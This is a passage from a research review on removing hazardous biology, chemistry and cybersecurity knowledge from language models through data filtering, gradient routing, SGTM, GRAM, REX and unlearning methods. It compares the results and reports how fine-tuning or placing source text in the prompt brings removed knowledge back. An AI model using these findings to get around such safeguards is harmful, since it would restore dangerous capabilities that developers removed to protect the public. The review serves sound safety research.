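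The resistance is limited in absolute terms, since the attack used less than 0.06% as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more. They expect that attackers would find it harder to collect good hazardous text than to run the fine-tuning.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic with a wider target. They used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. The models' accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and they kept their useful abilities.

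Two thirds of the above-chance score therefore survived. How much knowledge that represents depends on the models' original scores. On a four-option test, cutting the above-chance score by a third would lower a model from 75% to 58%, but would lower one that was barely better than guessing from 34% to 31%. The result also combines four kinds of weapon, so it can't show whether chemistry is easier to filter out than biology, and it was measured before any attempt to retrain the models.

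### What a filtered model can still do

A user can get around filtering by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. They had evidently kept enough general biology and reading ability to use facts they had never learned. Circuit breaking made the models fail even when the abstract was in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so a model may offer them little extra help.

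Filtering also seems to suit facts better than general tendencies. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how many documents teach the behaviour. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, while a model can be toxic without knowing anything in particular. If they are right, filtering should also work better on facts about cybersecurity than on the skill of finding security flaws, but they tested filtering only on biology.

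Planting false knowledge worked less well. When they added rewritten papers full of errors to the final phase of training, the filtered models often scored higher on WMDP-Bio. They suspect that even incorrect text about biology made the models better at guessing which option sounded right.

### The price of imperfect labels

How well a filter works depends on how accurately documents are labeled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier has a precision of 44% when it is strict enough to catch 98% of the target documents, so 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless. The paper attributes the loss of more than 8% of the training data to this low precision, although O'Brien and colleagues attribute that loss to the keyword list alone. Either way, a developer has to choose between discarding a lot of useful science and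 letting some hazardous text through.

Filtering out a domain is difficult partly because documents mix subjects. A harmless review article may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop the entire article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead. It reports that when medicine was filtered out this way, models with 1.8 billion parameters needed 7,000 times as much compute to learn it, and that the increase was greater for larger models.

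### Choosing which weights may learn

Instead of discarding the text, developers can restrict what it changes. At each step of training, a program computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the change that would reduce the model's error on the current text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the change to a weight w is

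Δw = −η · m · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, η is the learning rate, and m is 1 if this text may update this weight and 0 if it may not. The model still uses all its weights to make its prediction. The mask affects only where it learns from the result.

Cloud and colleagues first showed how precisely this method can place a concept. They trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text and, whenever the next word was "California", blocked the gradient through all but one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, they looked for the words most closely aligned with that entry. "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, even though the masks had never applied to those words. Adding a number to that entry made the model write about California.

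Cloud and colleagues chose this direction before training began, whereas in an ordinary model researchers would have had to search for it. The model then learned to represent related concepts along the same direction, which the researchers call absorption. Absorption is useful for removing a domain because labeling part of the domain's text can be enough to localize what the model learns from much of the rest.

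One gradient routing experiment added neurons to a small model, routed stories about forests and trees to them during training, and then deleted them to remove the topic. Filtering out the stories would have been the standard to match if all of them had been labeled, but with only some labeled, gradient routing removed the topic more effectively.

### Biology in one attention head per layer

Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. The previous version blocks gradients as they pass back through activations, which also distorts the gradients for weights in earlier layers. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then sets some of them to zero.

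Before training, the experimenters set aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the unwanted domain. The treatment of each text then depends on its label:

| Text | Weights used to predict | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted domain | All | Only those set aside |
| Labeled as something else | All except those set aside | All except those set aside |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

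The middle row teaches the rest of the model to work alone. Once training is finished, the experimenters set the reserved weights to zero.

The SGTM experiment used a small model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted domain. One comparison model was trained without the biology articles, and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the adjacent subjects than the broader filter, which had removed articles on them. SGTM needed about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge.

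Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Method of removal | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and adjacent subjects | 350 | 92 million |
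| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models are the baseline for judging these speeds. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed roughly two thirds of that amount to catch up, much like a model that had never read a biology article. The RMU model needed less than a tenth, which means most of the biology it had learned was still in its weights.

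Some of SGTM's resistance may come from general weakness, since the model had slightly less general knowledge than the filtered models. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. The two recovered biology at a similar rate in the later stages. That would make SGTM about as resistant as filtering, and still far more resistant than RMU.

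### Where unlabeled text ends up

The main advantage of SGTM over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues measured this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. They knew the language of every story, so they could choose how many labels to hide.

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was left unlabeled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the model. If the same labels had been used to filter the training data instead, all 144 million tokens would have gotten through. The leaked share stayed at 2% or less even with 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

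To see why, they ran Spanish stories through a trained model without any masks and computed the gradients. Relative to the size of the weights, the gradients were much larger in the reserved part than elsewhere. Training on labeled Spanish had specialized those weights for Spanish, so further Spanish text adjusted them most.

Spanish is an easy case because its words rarely occur in English stories. Unlabeled virology shares most of its words with medicine, so more of it might leak. The biology experiment is closer to a real application, since Wikipedia articles on medicine contain some biology that the labels miss. However, its models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP.

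### A module for each domain

A filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer that wants one version for the public and another for vaccine researchers has to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method intended to produce many versions from a single training run.

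GRAM adds several small MLPs, or modules, beside the main MLP in each layer. Roland and colleagues used four, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The output of the layer is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main MLP, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0. The main MLP is always on. A text on virology also switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the shared weights only half the time. General text always updates the shared weights, and one time in five a randomly chosen module is on as well, so that the model learns to cope with its presence. Anyone running the finished model can then choose which modules to keep.

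They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of the four domains. The general papers went through the same processing as the specialized ones, so that a module could not gain an advantage just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

#### Measuring a loss of knowledge in compute

Models this small do poorly on multiple-choice questions, so Roland and colleagues measured how well they predict text. A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, because the last small improvements in training cost far more compute than the first large ones. They therefore converted losses into amounts of training. For each domain, they fitted a curve to the loss of an ordinary model after s steps:

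L(s) = A(s + s₀)^−α

Solving this for s gives the number of steps that the ordinary model needs to reach any loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is s(ℓ) for the model under test divided by s(ℓ) for the fully trained ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 in virology means that the model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. No method comes close to zero, the ratio for perfect removal, because even a model that has read no virology learns English and general science from its other text. It is therefore more useful to compare a model's ratio with that of a filtered model than with zero.

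Exact figures exist for a smaller test on children's stories, which used four topics, such as alien encounters, as its domains. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
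| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering in every column, though filtering required five separate models. Fine-tuning restored almost everything that MaxEnt had removed. The 800-million-parameter models followed the same pattern on the four technical domains.

Roland and colleagues plot the technical domains separately but state exact figures only for virology. With its module fully on, the model's compute ratio in virology was about 0.98, and turning the module down gradually lowered the model's performance in virology but not on general text. The same happened in the other three domains. In sample sentences, switching off a module mostly hurt predictions of specialist words, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes or "fission" in one about nuclei, and barely affected ordinary words. The experimenters picked these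 sentences as illustrations, so they are weaker evidence than the averages.

#### Half the labels, and larger models

With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and trained a small add-on for each domain. But performance generally fell when several add-ons were active at once, whereas GRAM's modules worked together. GRAM was also more tolerant of missing labels.

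To test that tolerance, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the add-on method had to treat unlabeled text as general text, whereas GRAM used and updated every part of the model on that text. The compute ratio on removed knowledge, averaged over the four domains, was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for each of the other two. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption, but they haven't tested this directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller than in their other experiments to get a good result.

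Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger ones. As the models grew, filtering and GRAM both removed more of the unwanted domains compared with an ordinary model of the same size, and general knowledge stayed close to normal. They suggest that a small model improves at virology mostly by improving at English, which it can learn from any text, while a large model has already learned English, so more of its improvement comes from virology papers, which other text can't replace.

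If that trend continues, larger models will not easily rebuild a filtered domain from their general knowledge. However, predicting the next word of a paper depends more on knowing names and facts than on working out new procedures, and working out procedures is where a more capable model would be expected to fill the gaps. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each. The larger models resisted fine-tuning better, but the attack used the same amount of text at every size, while the models' training data grew a hundredfold.

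Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Developers can also control access without removing anything, for example by training a model to refuse or by screening its answers. But Roland and colleagues point out that this leaves the capability in the model, where an attacker may be able to bring it out.

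### Moving knowledge into new experts

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place when training begins. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from a finished mixture-of-experts model and try to move hazardous knowledge into experts that they can delete. Their method, REX, has three main steps:

1. They count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference, add the copies to the model, and weaken the originals.
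2. They train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the added experts, and general text only the original ones, which have to manage without the added experts. Two extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the added experts and general text elsewhere.
3. They delete the added experts and apply RMU to the rest of the model to clean up what remains.

REX was tested on three models with 26 billion parameters or more, much larger than the models in most unlearning studies. In Qwen3.5, which has 256 experts in each layer, deleting the added experts lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 80.8% to 32.4%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 2.9 points.

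As a control, they randomly deleted eight original experts per layer, instead of the added ones, from another model, Intern-S2. WMDP-Bio accuracy averaged 78.9% over five random choices, compared with 79.4% before deletion. Deleting the added experts lowered it to 64.3%, so the effect depended on which experts were deleted, not just how many. MMLU accuracy was about 82% either way.

#### What the deletion removes and what RMU hides

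The 48.4-point drop was measurable only after the RMU cleanup. Jin and colleagues cleaned the rest of the model first, put the added experts back to get 80.8%, and took them out again to get 32.4%. The table separates the steps, with WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent:

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Added experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
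| Cleanup of the original model, no added experts | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Added experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned with the added experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

After correcting for guessing, the models kept 65% to 84% of their biology knowledge when the added experts were removed without cleanup. Most of the knowledge was still available outside those experts.

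Jin and colleagues take the recovery to 80.8% as evidence that the added experts store the missing knowledge, but it could also have another cause. The cleanup changed experts in only three early layers, where it scrambles the activations on hazardous text. With the added experts back, the model can route that text through them instead of the scrambled experts, and the later layers, which the cleanup didn't change, can supply the facts as before. If so, the better measure of what the added experts hold is the 18.9-point drop from deleting them without cleanup, which took Qwen3.5 from 81.8% to 62.9%.

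The fine-tuning results fit this explanation. Jin and colleagues trained the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life sciences removed. When they fine-tuned the cleaned models directly, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores before the cleanup. Fine-tuning restored the knowledge that RMU had hidden, but not the knowledge removed with the added experts.

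Keeping the added experts attached during fine-tuning gave a better result, because the router sent related text to them and the changes disappeared when Jin and colleagues deleted those experts. Qwen3.5 then ended at 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. Only the developer can do this, because the public model doesn't include the added experts. The row for direct fine-tuning is therefore a better guide to what someone who downloads the model could recover.

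REX also removed a good deal of ordinary biology. Ten MMLU subjects in biology and health make up 15% of the test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in the overall score. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on these subjects after deletion and cleanup, and 85.8% after cleanup alone. The general text used in training came from educational web pages and included nothing specifically to protect medical knowledge, so the loss may be due as much to the training data as to entanglement.

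### Storage in an ordinary model

In SGTM and GRAM, the experimenters choose where the domain will go before training begins. A successful deletion therefore shows that training can put biology in a small, separate part of the model, but not that ordinary training would do so. Wybitul and colleagues' six models also show that whether a domain is localized or diffuse depends on how the model was trained as well as on the subject.

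REX starts from ordinary models, so its results offer a few hints about how such models store knowledge. Before any relocation, the eight copied experts received 17% to 27% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text, although they made up only about 3% to 6% of the experts in each layer. In the biology run on Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues also kept the copies fixed during training, so apart from some random noise, these experts could contain only what the original experts had. Deleting them still removed about a third of the model's above-chance score, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge was concentrated in those experts from the start. The evidence is indirect, since the surrounding experts and the router had changed in the meantime.

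In the GRAM experiments on the children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on a special topic could update the shared weights. Going from never to always raised the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics they kept and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics they removed. Sharing weights helped the model learn each topic but made the topic harder to remove. Ordinary training doesn't limit this sharing, so some entanglement is probably the normal result of efficient learning.

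The labels also limit what any of these methods can separate. GRAM's virology module learned from virology papers of every kind, including vaccine papers, so switching it off removes both harmful and helpful knowledge. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Sterile technique is an example, because even if a developer routed every text about dangerous bacteria into a removable module, the shared weights would still learn the technique from texts about brewing.

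## How the domains compare on the same tests

Results for biology and cybersecurity are hard to compare if they come from different models, methods or training texts, because each of these can change how easy a domain seems to remove. Few studies have applied one procedure to several domains in the same model, and some of those don't allow a ranking. Tamirisa and colleagues used the same methods on all three hazardous domains, but their forget sets differed in quality. Roland and colleagues gave GRAM equal amounts of text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, but averaged most of their results over the four.

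### Switching off many heads at once

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that a model needs for one ability but not for others. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Testing each head separately takes 1,024 runs of a benchmark, and choosing five heads one after another takes 5,120. Bair and colleagues usually needed only 100 or 200 runs, because they switched off many heads at once:

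1. In each run, they set the outputs of a random group of heads to zero and record the model's score. For the math benchmark, a group has about 20 heads. They balance the groups so that every head is off about equally often.
2. They use all the scores together to estimate how much each head matters.
3. They switch off the five most important heads and test the model on the full benchmark.

The second step assumes that the effects of the heads add up:

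y ≈ β₀ + Φx

Here y lists the scores and β₀ is the score with every head on. Each row of Φ describes one run, with a one for every head that was off and a zero for the rest, and xⱼ is the change in score from losing head j. With 100 scores and 1,024 unknowns, countless values of x fit equally well. Bair and colleagues therefore use Lasso regression, which minimizes

(1/2M) ‖y − β₀ − Φx‖² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

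where M is the number of runs. The second term penalizes every nonzero estimate, so most of them shrink to zero. This works well only if a few heads account for most of the effect.

Some skills depend on a few attention heads. Switching off five heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 41 points on math word problems and 12 on short programming tasks, while its average on four general benchmarks fell by about one point. Switching off five random heads lowered the math score by about 6 points and the programming score by about 1. Two heads caused most of the loss in math, and every search method that Bair and colleagues tried found both of them. Earlier research had found that one of these heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. In three Qwen models, switching off five heads lowered scores on the programming tasks by 35 to 49 points, so how localized coding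 looks depends heavily on the model.

The search found nothing comparable for hazardous knowledge. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after ablating heads, first the five chosen for each domain in the 8B model, then one shared head in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, five heads per domain | Llama 3.2 3B, one shared head |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 72.5 → 72.0 | 64.5 → 23.4 |
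| WMDP-Chem | 53.2 → 50.0 | 45.1 → 24.8 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 45.9 → 43.3 | 40.7 → 25.6 |
| MMLU | – | 60.4 → 23.7 |

After correction for guessing, the 8B model lost 1% of its score in biology, 11% in chemistry and 12% in cybersecurity. The chemistry loss amounts to about 13 questions, and switching off the top head alone had raised the score by about six questions. No other search method produced a large drop either. Two of the four search methods picked the same last-layer head for biology, cybersecurity and arithmetic. Since that head matters for three such different subjects, it probably helps to produce the answer rather than storing knowledge of any of them.

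### One head for every multiple-choice test

In the right-hand column of the table, one head out of 672 takes all three domains to chance. This head probably helps the model connect letters with options, so the drop probably doesn't mean that the dangerous knowledge is localized there. The head also takes MMLU, which covers subjects from law to astronomy, to chance, but it barely changes the model's scores in math, programming and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. ARC is also multiple choice, but evaluators usually score it by the probability of each answer's text, while WMDP and MMLU ask for a letter. Bair and colleagues found a second such head in the 3B model and one in a 1B model, but none in the 8B model.

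The 3B model lost 41 points in biology, 20 in chemistry and 15 in cybersecurity. Its scores fell essentially to chance in all three domains, so the drops differ only because the starting scores did.

### Why heads may be the wrong place to look

Experiments on single facts suggest that MLPs retrieve the facts stored about a subject, while attention moves the result to where it is used. Switching off attention heads leaves every MLP intact. A few heads can still be essential for arithmetic, because almost every problem requires the model to pick out the numbers. Questions about hundreds of unrelated viruses or programs may have no such shared step, apart from choosing an answer letter. Bair and colleagues define a task as behaviour that does not rest solely on facts or memorization, a definition that fits much of WMDP poorly.

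The method can also miss heads that back each other up. If either of two heads can produce the answer on its own, switching off just one has no effect, so a formula that only adds up separate effects leaves out the effect of losing both.

Even math, which depends on a few essential heads, needs others too. When Bair and colleagues kept only the heads specific to a task and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly. Their results show that skills can depend on a few heads, and that hazardous facts don't seem to rely on a few heads of their own. The results don't establish how compactly the MLPs store those facts.

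### Biology and cybersecurity in the same large models

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are MLPs, so REX, which moves a domain into added experts and deletes them, acts closer to where facts are likely to be. Jin and colleagues applied it separately to biology and cybersecurity. In Qwen3.5, deletion followed by an RMU cleanup lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 83.2% to 32.4% and WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 57.6% to 28.2%. Biology lost 51 points and cybersecurity only 29, but the share of above-chance accuracy removed is

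(before − after) / (before − 25)

which gives

- biology: (83.2 − 32.4) / (83.2 − 25) = 50.8 / 58.2 ≈ 87%
- cybersecurity: (57.6 − 28.2) / (57.6 − 25) = 29.4 / 32.6 ≈ 90%

The table repeats this calculation for all three models. Its last row gives the share of RMU's effect that remained after models treated with RMU alone were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. This share is the drop from the original score to the final score, divided by the drop from the original score to the score just after unlearning.

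| Biology / cybersecurity, in percent | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by deleting the added experts | 35 / 44 | 33 / 41 | 16 / 10 |
| Removed by deletion and cleanup | 87 / 90 | 92 / 96 | 84 / 83 |
| RMU's effect remaining after fine-tuning | 13 / 56 | 3 / 33 | 36 / 63 |

REX removed slightly more cybersecurity knowledge than biology knowledge in two of the three models, although it should have removed less if cybersecurity were simply the more diffuse domain. Before any training, the eight experts per layer that Jin and colleagues chose to copy received 15% to 22% of the routing weight on cybersecurity text, compared with 17% to 27% on biology text. By this measure, the two domains are about equally concentrated.

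The fine-tuning results also count against a simple ranking, since RMU's effect on cybersecurity lasted better in every model. But how well an edit lasts is weak evidence of where knowledge is located, and it depends on the method. NPO removed 12% of Qwen3.5's above-chance biology score, and all of that loss remained after fine-tuning. It removed 48% of the model's above-chance cybersecurity score, but only about half of that loss remained.

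### Unequal conditions

The REX comparison uses the same models and general procedure, but the conditions for the two domains still differed in several ways.

Qwen3.5 started with 58 points above chance in biology and only 33 in cybersecurity, so the same random error has a larger effect on the cybersecurity percentage. The difference between 87% and 90% is well within that error. Based on the audit of WMDP-Cyber, a model that starts at about 58% and loses only the dangerous knowledge should still score between 30% and 37%. Qwen3.5's cybersecurity score fell to 28.2%, so the model has probably lost some ordinary knowledge of computers as well.

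Jin and colleagues moved knowledge into the added experts of Qwen3.5 using a forget set of 164 million tokens for biology but only 7 million for cybersecurity. They also ran the RMU baseline at a learning rate five times higher for cybersecurity than for biology. For cybersecurity, they kept the version with the best balance between forgetting and general knowledge, while for biology they used the final version. These choices could explain why RMU's effect lasted longer on cybersecurity.

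Jin and colleagues removed some of these differences in a control experiment that applied the RMU cleanup directly to the original models. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, they used the same layers, strength and learning rate in both domains. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 retained 11% of the effect on biology and 55% of the effect on cybersecurity, while Intern-S2 retained 5% and 51%. Differences in learning rate therefore can't explain most of the gap between the domains, though differences in the amount of forget text still could.

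The fine-tuning data may also have helped cybersecurity knowledge return, because Jin and colleagues removed life-science text from it but mention no similar step for computing. However, the same fine-tuning lowered the unmodified Qwen3.5's cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 55.3%. With that lower score as the reference, 49% of the RMU baseline's effect remained instead of 56%.

### Subjects that barely count in the average

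Removing biology knowledge with REX lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 5.2 points, while removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered it by 1.7. The loss for cybersecurity is about a third as large mainly because MMLU has fewer questions on related subjects. Ten subjects in biology and health make up 15% of its questions, while four in computer science make up 3%.

On those neighbouring subjects alone, removing biology lowered accuracy by 20.0 points (from 86.9% to 66.9%) and removing cybersecurity lowered it by 23.3 (from 81.8% to 58.5%). Accuracy on all other subjects fell by 1.1 points after the removal of cybersecurity. If computer science also made up 15% of the test, the total drop would have been about

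0.15 × 23.3 + 0.85 × 1.1 ≈ 4.4 points

which is close to the figure for biology. In Gemma 4, the neighbouring subjects lost about 22 points in both domains. In Intern-S2, they lost 20.5 in biology and 15.3 in cybersecurity. Removing either domain therefore did similar damage nearby, as far as four-option questions can show.

Programming is the adjacent ability that matters most for cybersecurity, but Jin and colleagues report no coding test, even in their appendices. They tested school science, common sense, math word problems and instruction following. Of these, math problems are perhaps the closest to programming. Gemma 4's math score fell from 71.4% to 53.6% after cybersecurity removal and to 66.0% after biology removal. However, the cybersecurity removal used a learning rate 200 times higher in that model, and the other two models showed no such difference.

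WMDP-Cyber can't replace a coding test, because a model can evidently lose much of its ability to write working code and still answer questions about hacking just as well. When Bair and colleagues switched off one attention head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's score fell from 68.3% to zero on a standard coding benchmark, but by only 14 points on another. Its WMDP-Cyber score rose by 0.3 points.

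### The same recipe for a fictional world

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, compared biology and cybersecurity in five more models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), trains a model to write about a subject as a novice would. For each next token, the target probability is proportional to

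P(token) · [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

All three probabilities come from the model itself, which processes the text once with no introduction, once with an introduction attributing it to a novice, and once with one attributing it to an expert. Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.2 with no introduction, 0.1 with the novice introduction and 0.4 with the expert one. With η = 1, its weight falls to 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.05 before rescaling.

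ELM removed 82% to 88% of the above-chance score in biology and 89% to 94% in cybersecurity. RepNoise, an older method that pushes the model's representations of harmful text towards noise, produced the opposite ranking. In Zephyr 7B, it removed 88% in biology but only 34% in cybersecurity. It also removed a larger share in biology than in cybersecurity in two versions of Llama 3 8B. The ranking therefore depends on the method, as it did in the experiments that included chemistry.

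Unequal forget sets are a smaller problem in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, which also covers Harry Potter, because every domain's forget set was made the same way. GPT-4o-mini received only the domain's name. It divided the domain into ten subfields, listed topics for four kinds of reader, from schoolchildren to doctoral students, and wrote 4,000 textbook chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy removed with these texts, with the average percentage change on three general tests in brackets.

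| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Mistral 7B | 86% (−9.4) | 104% (−2.4) | 99% (−1.3) |
| ELM, Mistral 7B | 79% (−22.7) | 91% (−6.8) | 76% (−4.0) |
| RMU, Llama 3 8B | 47% (+0.3) | 93% (−8.6) | 98% (−2.4) |
| Circuit breaking, Llama 3 8B | 72% (−4.1) | 97% (0.0) | 99% (+0.6) |

(A share above 100% means that the model scored slightly below chance.)

In three of the four rows, the methods removed almost all of the measured knowledge of Harry Potter with few side effects. This is the best direct evidence that a fictional world is easier to remove than biology, although cybersecurity is almost as easy. But all three tests are multiple-choice and the experiments included no retraining, so the results show how easily the methods suppress each domain, not how completely they remove it.

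The paper's own combined score would have hidden part of this pattern because it rises with the percentage drop from the starting accuracy. Bringing Mistral exactly to chance with no side effects scores 33 points for Harry Potter but only 20 for cybersecurity, where the model began at 41.5%.

The choice of method also affects how entangled a domain appears. With the generated cybersecurity text, both RMU and circuit breaking reduced Mistral's WMDP-Cyber accuracy to the level of random guessing. RMU barely lowered its accuracy in MMLU computer security, from 66.0% to 64.7%, while circuit breaking cut it to 33.7%. If only circuit breaking had been tested, hazardous cybersecurity knowledge would have looked inseparable from general computer security knowledge. The MMLU subject has only about 100 questions, but sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the methods.

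Simpler forget sets also worked better for cybersecurity than for biology. When the forget set contained only key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed for each keyword, RMU still lowered Mistral's cybersecurity score to chance but left its biology score at 45.7%. In Llama, the same approach lowered the cybersecurity score to about 40% and had no effect on biology. Text that triggers forgetting is apparently easier to write for cybersecurity, which fits the earlier finding that methods can suppress cybersecurity facts by reacting to computing in general.

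### The five kinds of knowledge side by side

The ratings below draw on these comparisons and on separate experiments on each kind of knowledge. They are rough judgments, because no study has tested all five kinds in one model. "Empty" marks a question that no experiment has answered. Cybersecurity has two entries in most cells because models may store facts about attacks differently from the ability to find new flaws.

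| | Spread | Entanglement | Ease of labeling | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | Moderate: small regions can control a fact, but other routes to it often remain | Usually low; higher for facts learned in the same passage | Easy: each fact has a named subject | Strong, though many tests use invented facts |
| Fictional world | Low to moderate: fewer features than most concepts, but reachable by several routes | Low: some losses in related topics | Very easy: distinctive names | Moderate: several methods, little retraining |
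| Biology | Moderate: a few experts per layer hold part of it | High with virology, lower with general biology | Easy by topic, hard by harmful or harmless use | Strongest of the hazardous domains, but mostly multiple choice |
| Chemistry | Empty: ablation of heads says little about stored facts | Empty: no scores for ordinary chemistry | Probably easy for named substances, hard for reactions; no public forget set | Weak |
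| Cybersecurity | Recall: similar to biology. Finding flaws: empty | Recall: low to high, depending on the method. Finding flaws: empty | Easy for known attacks, hard for code that teaches the same skills | Moderate for recall, none for finding flaws |
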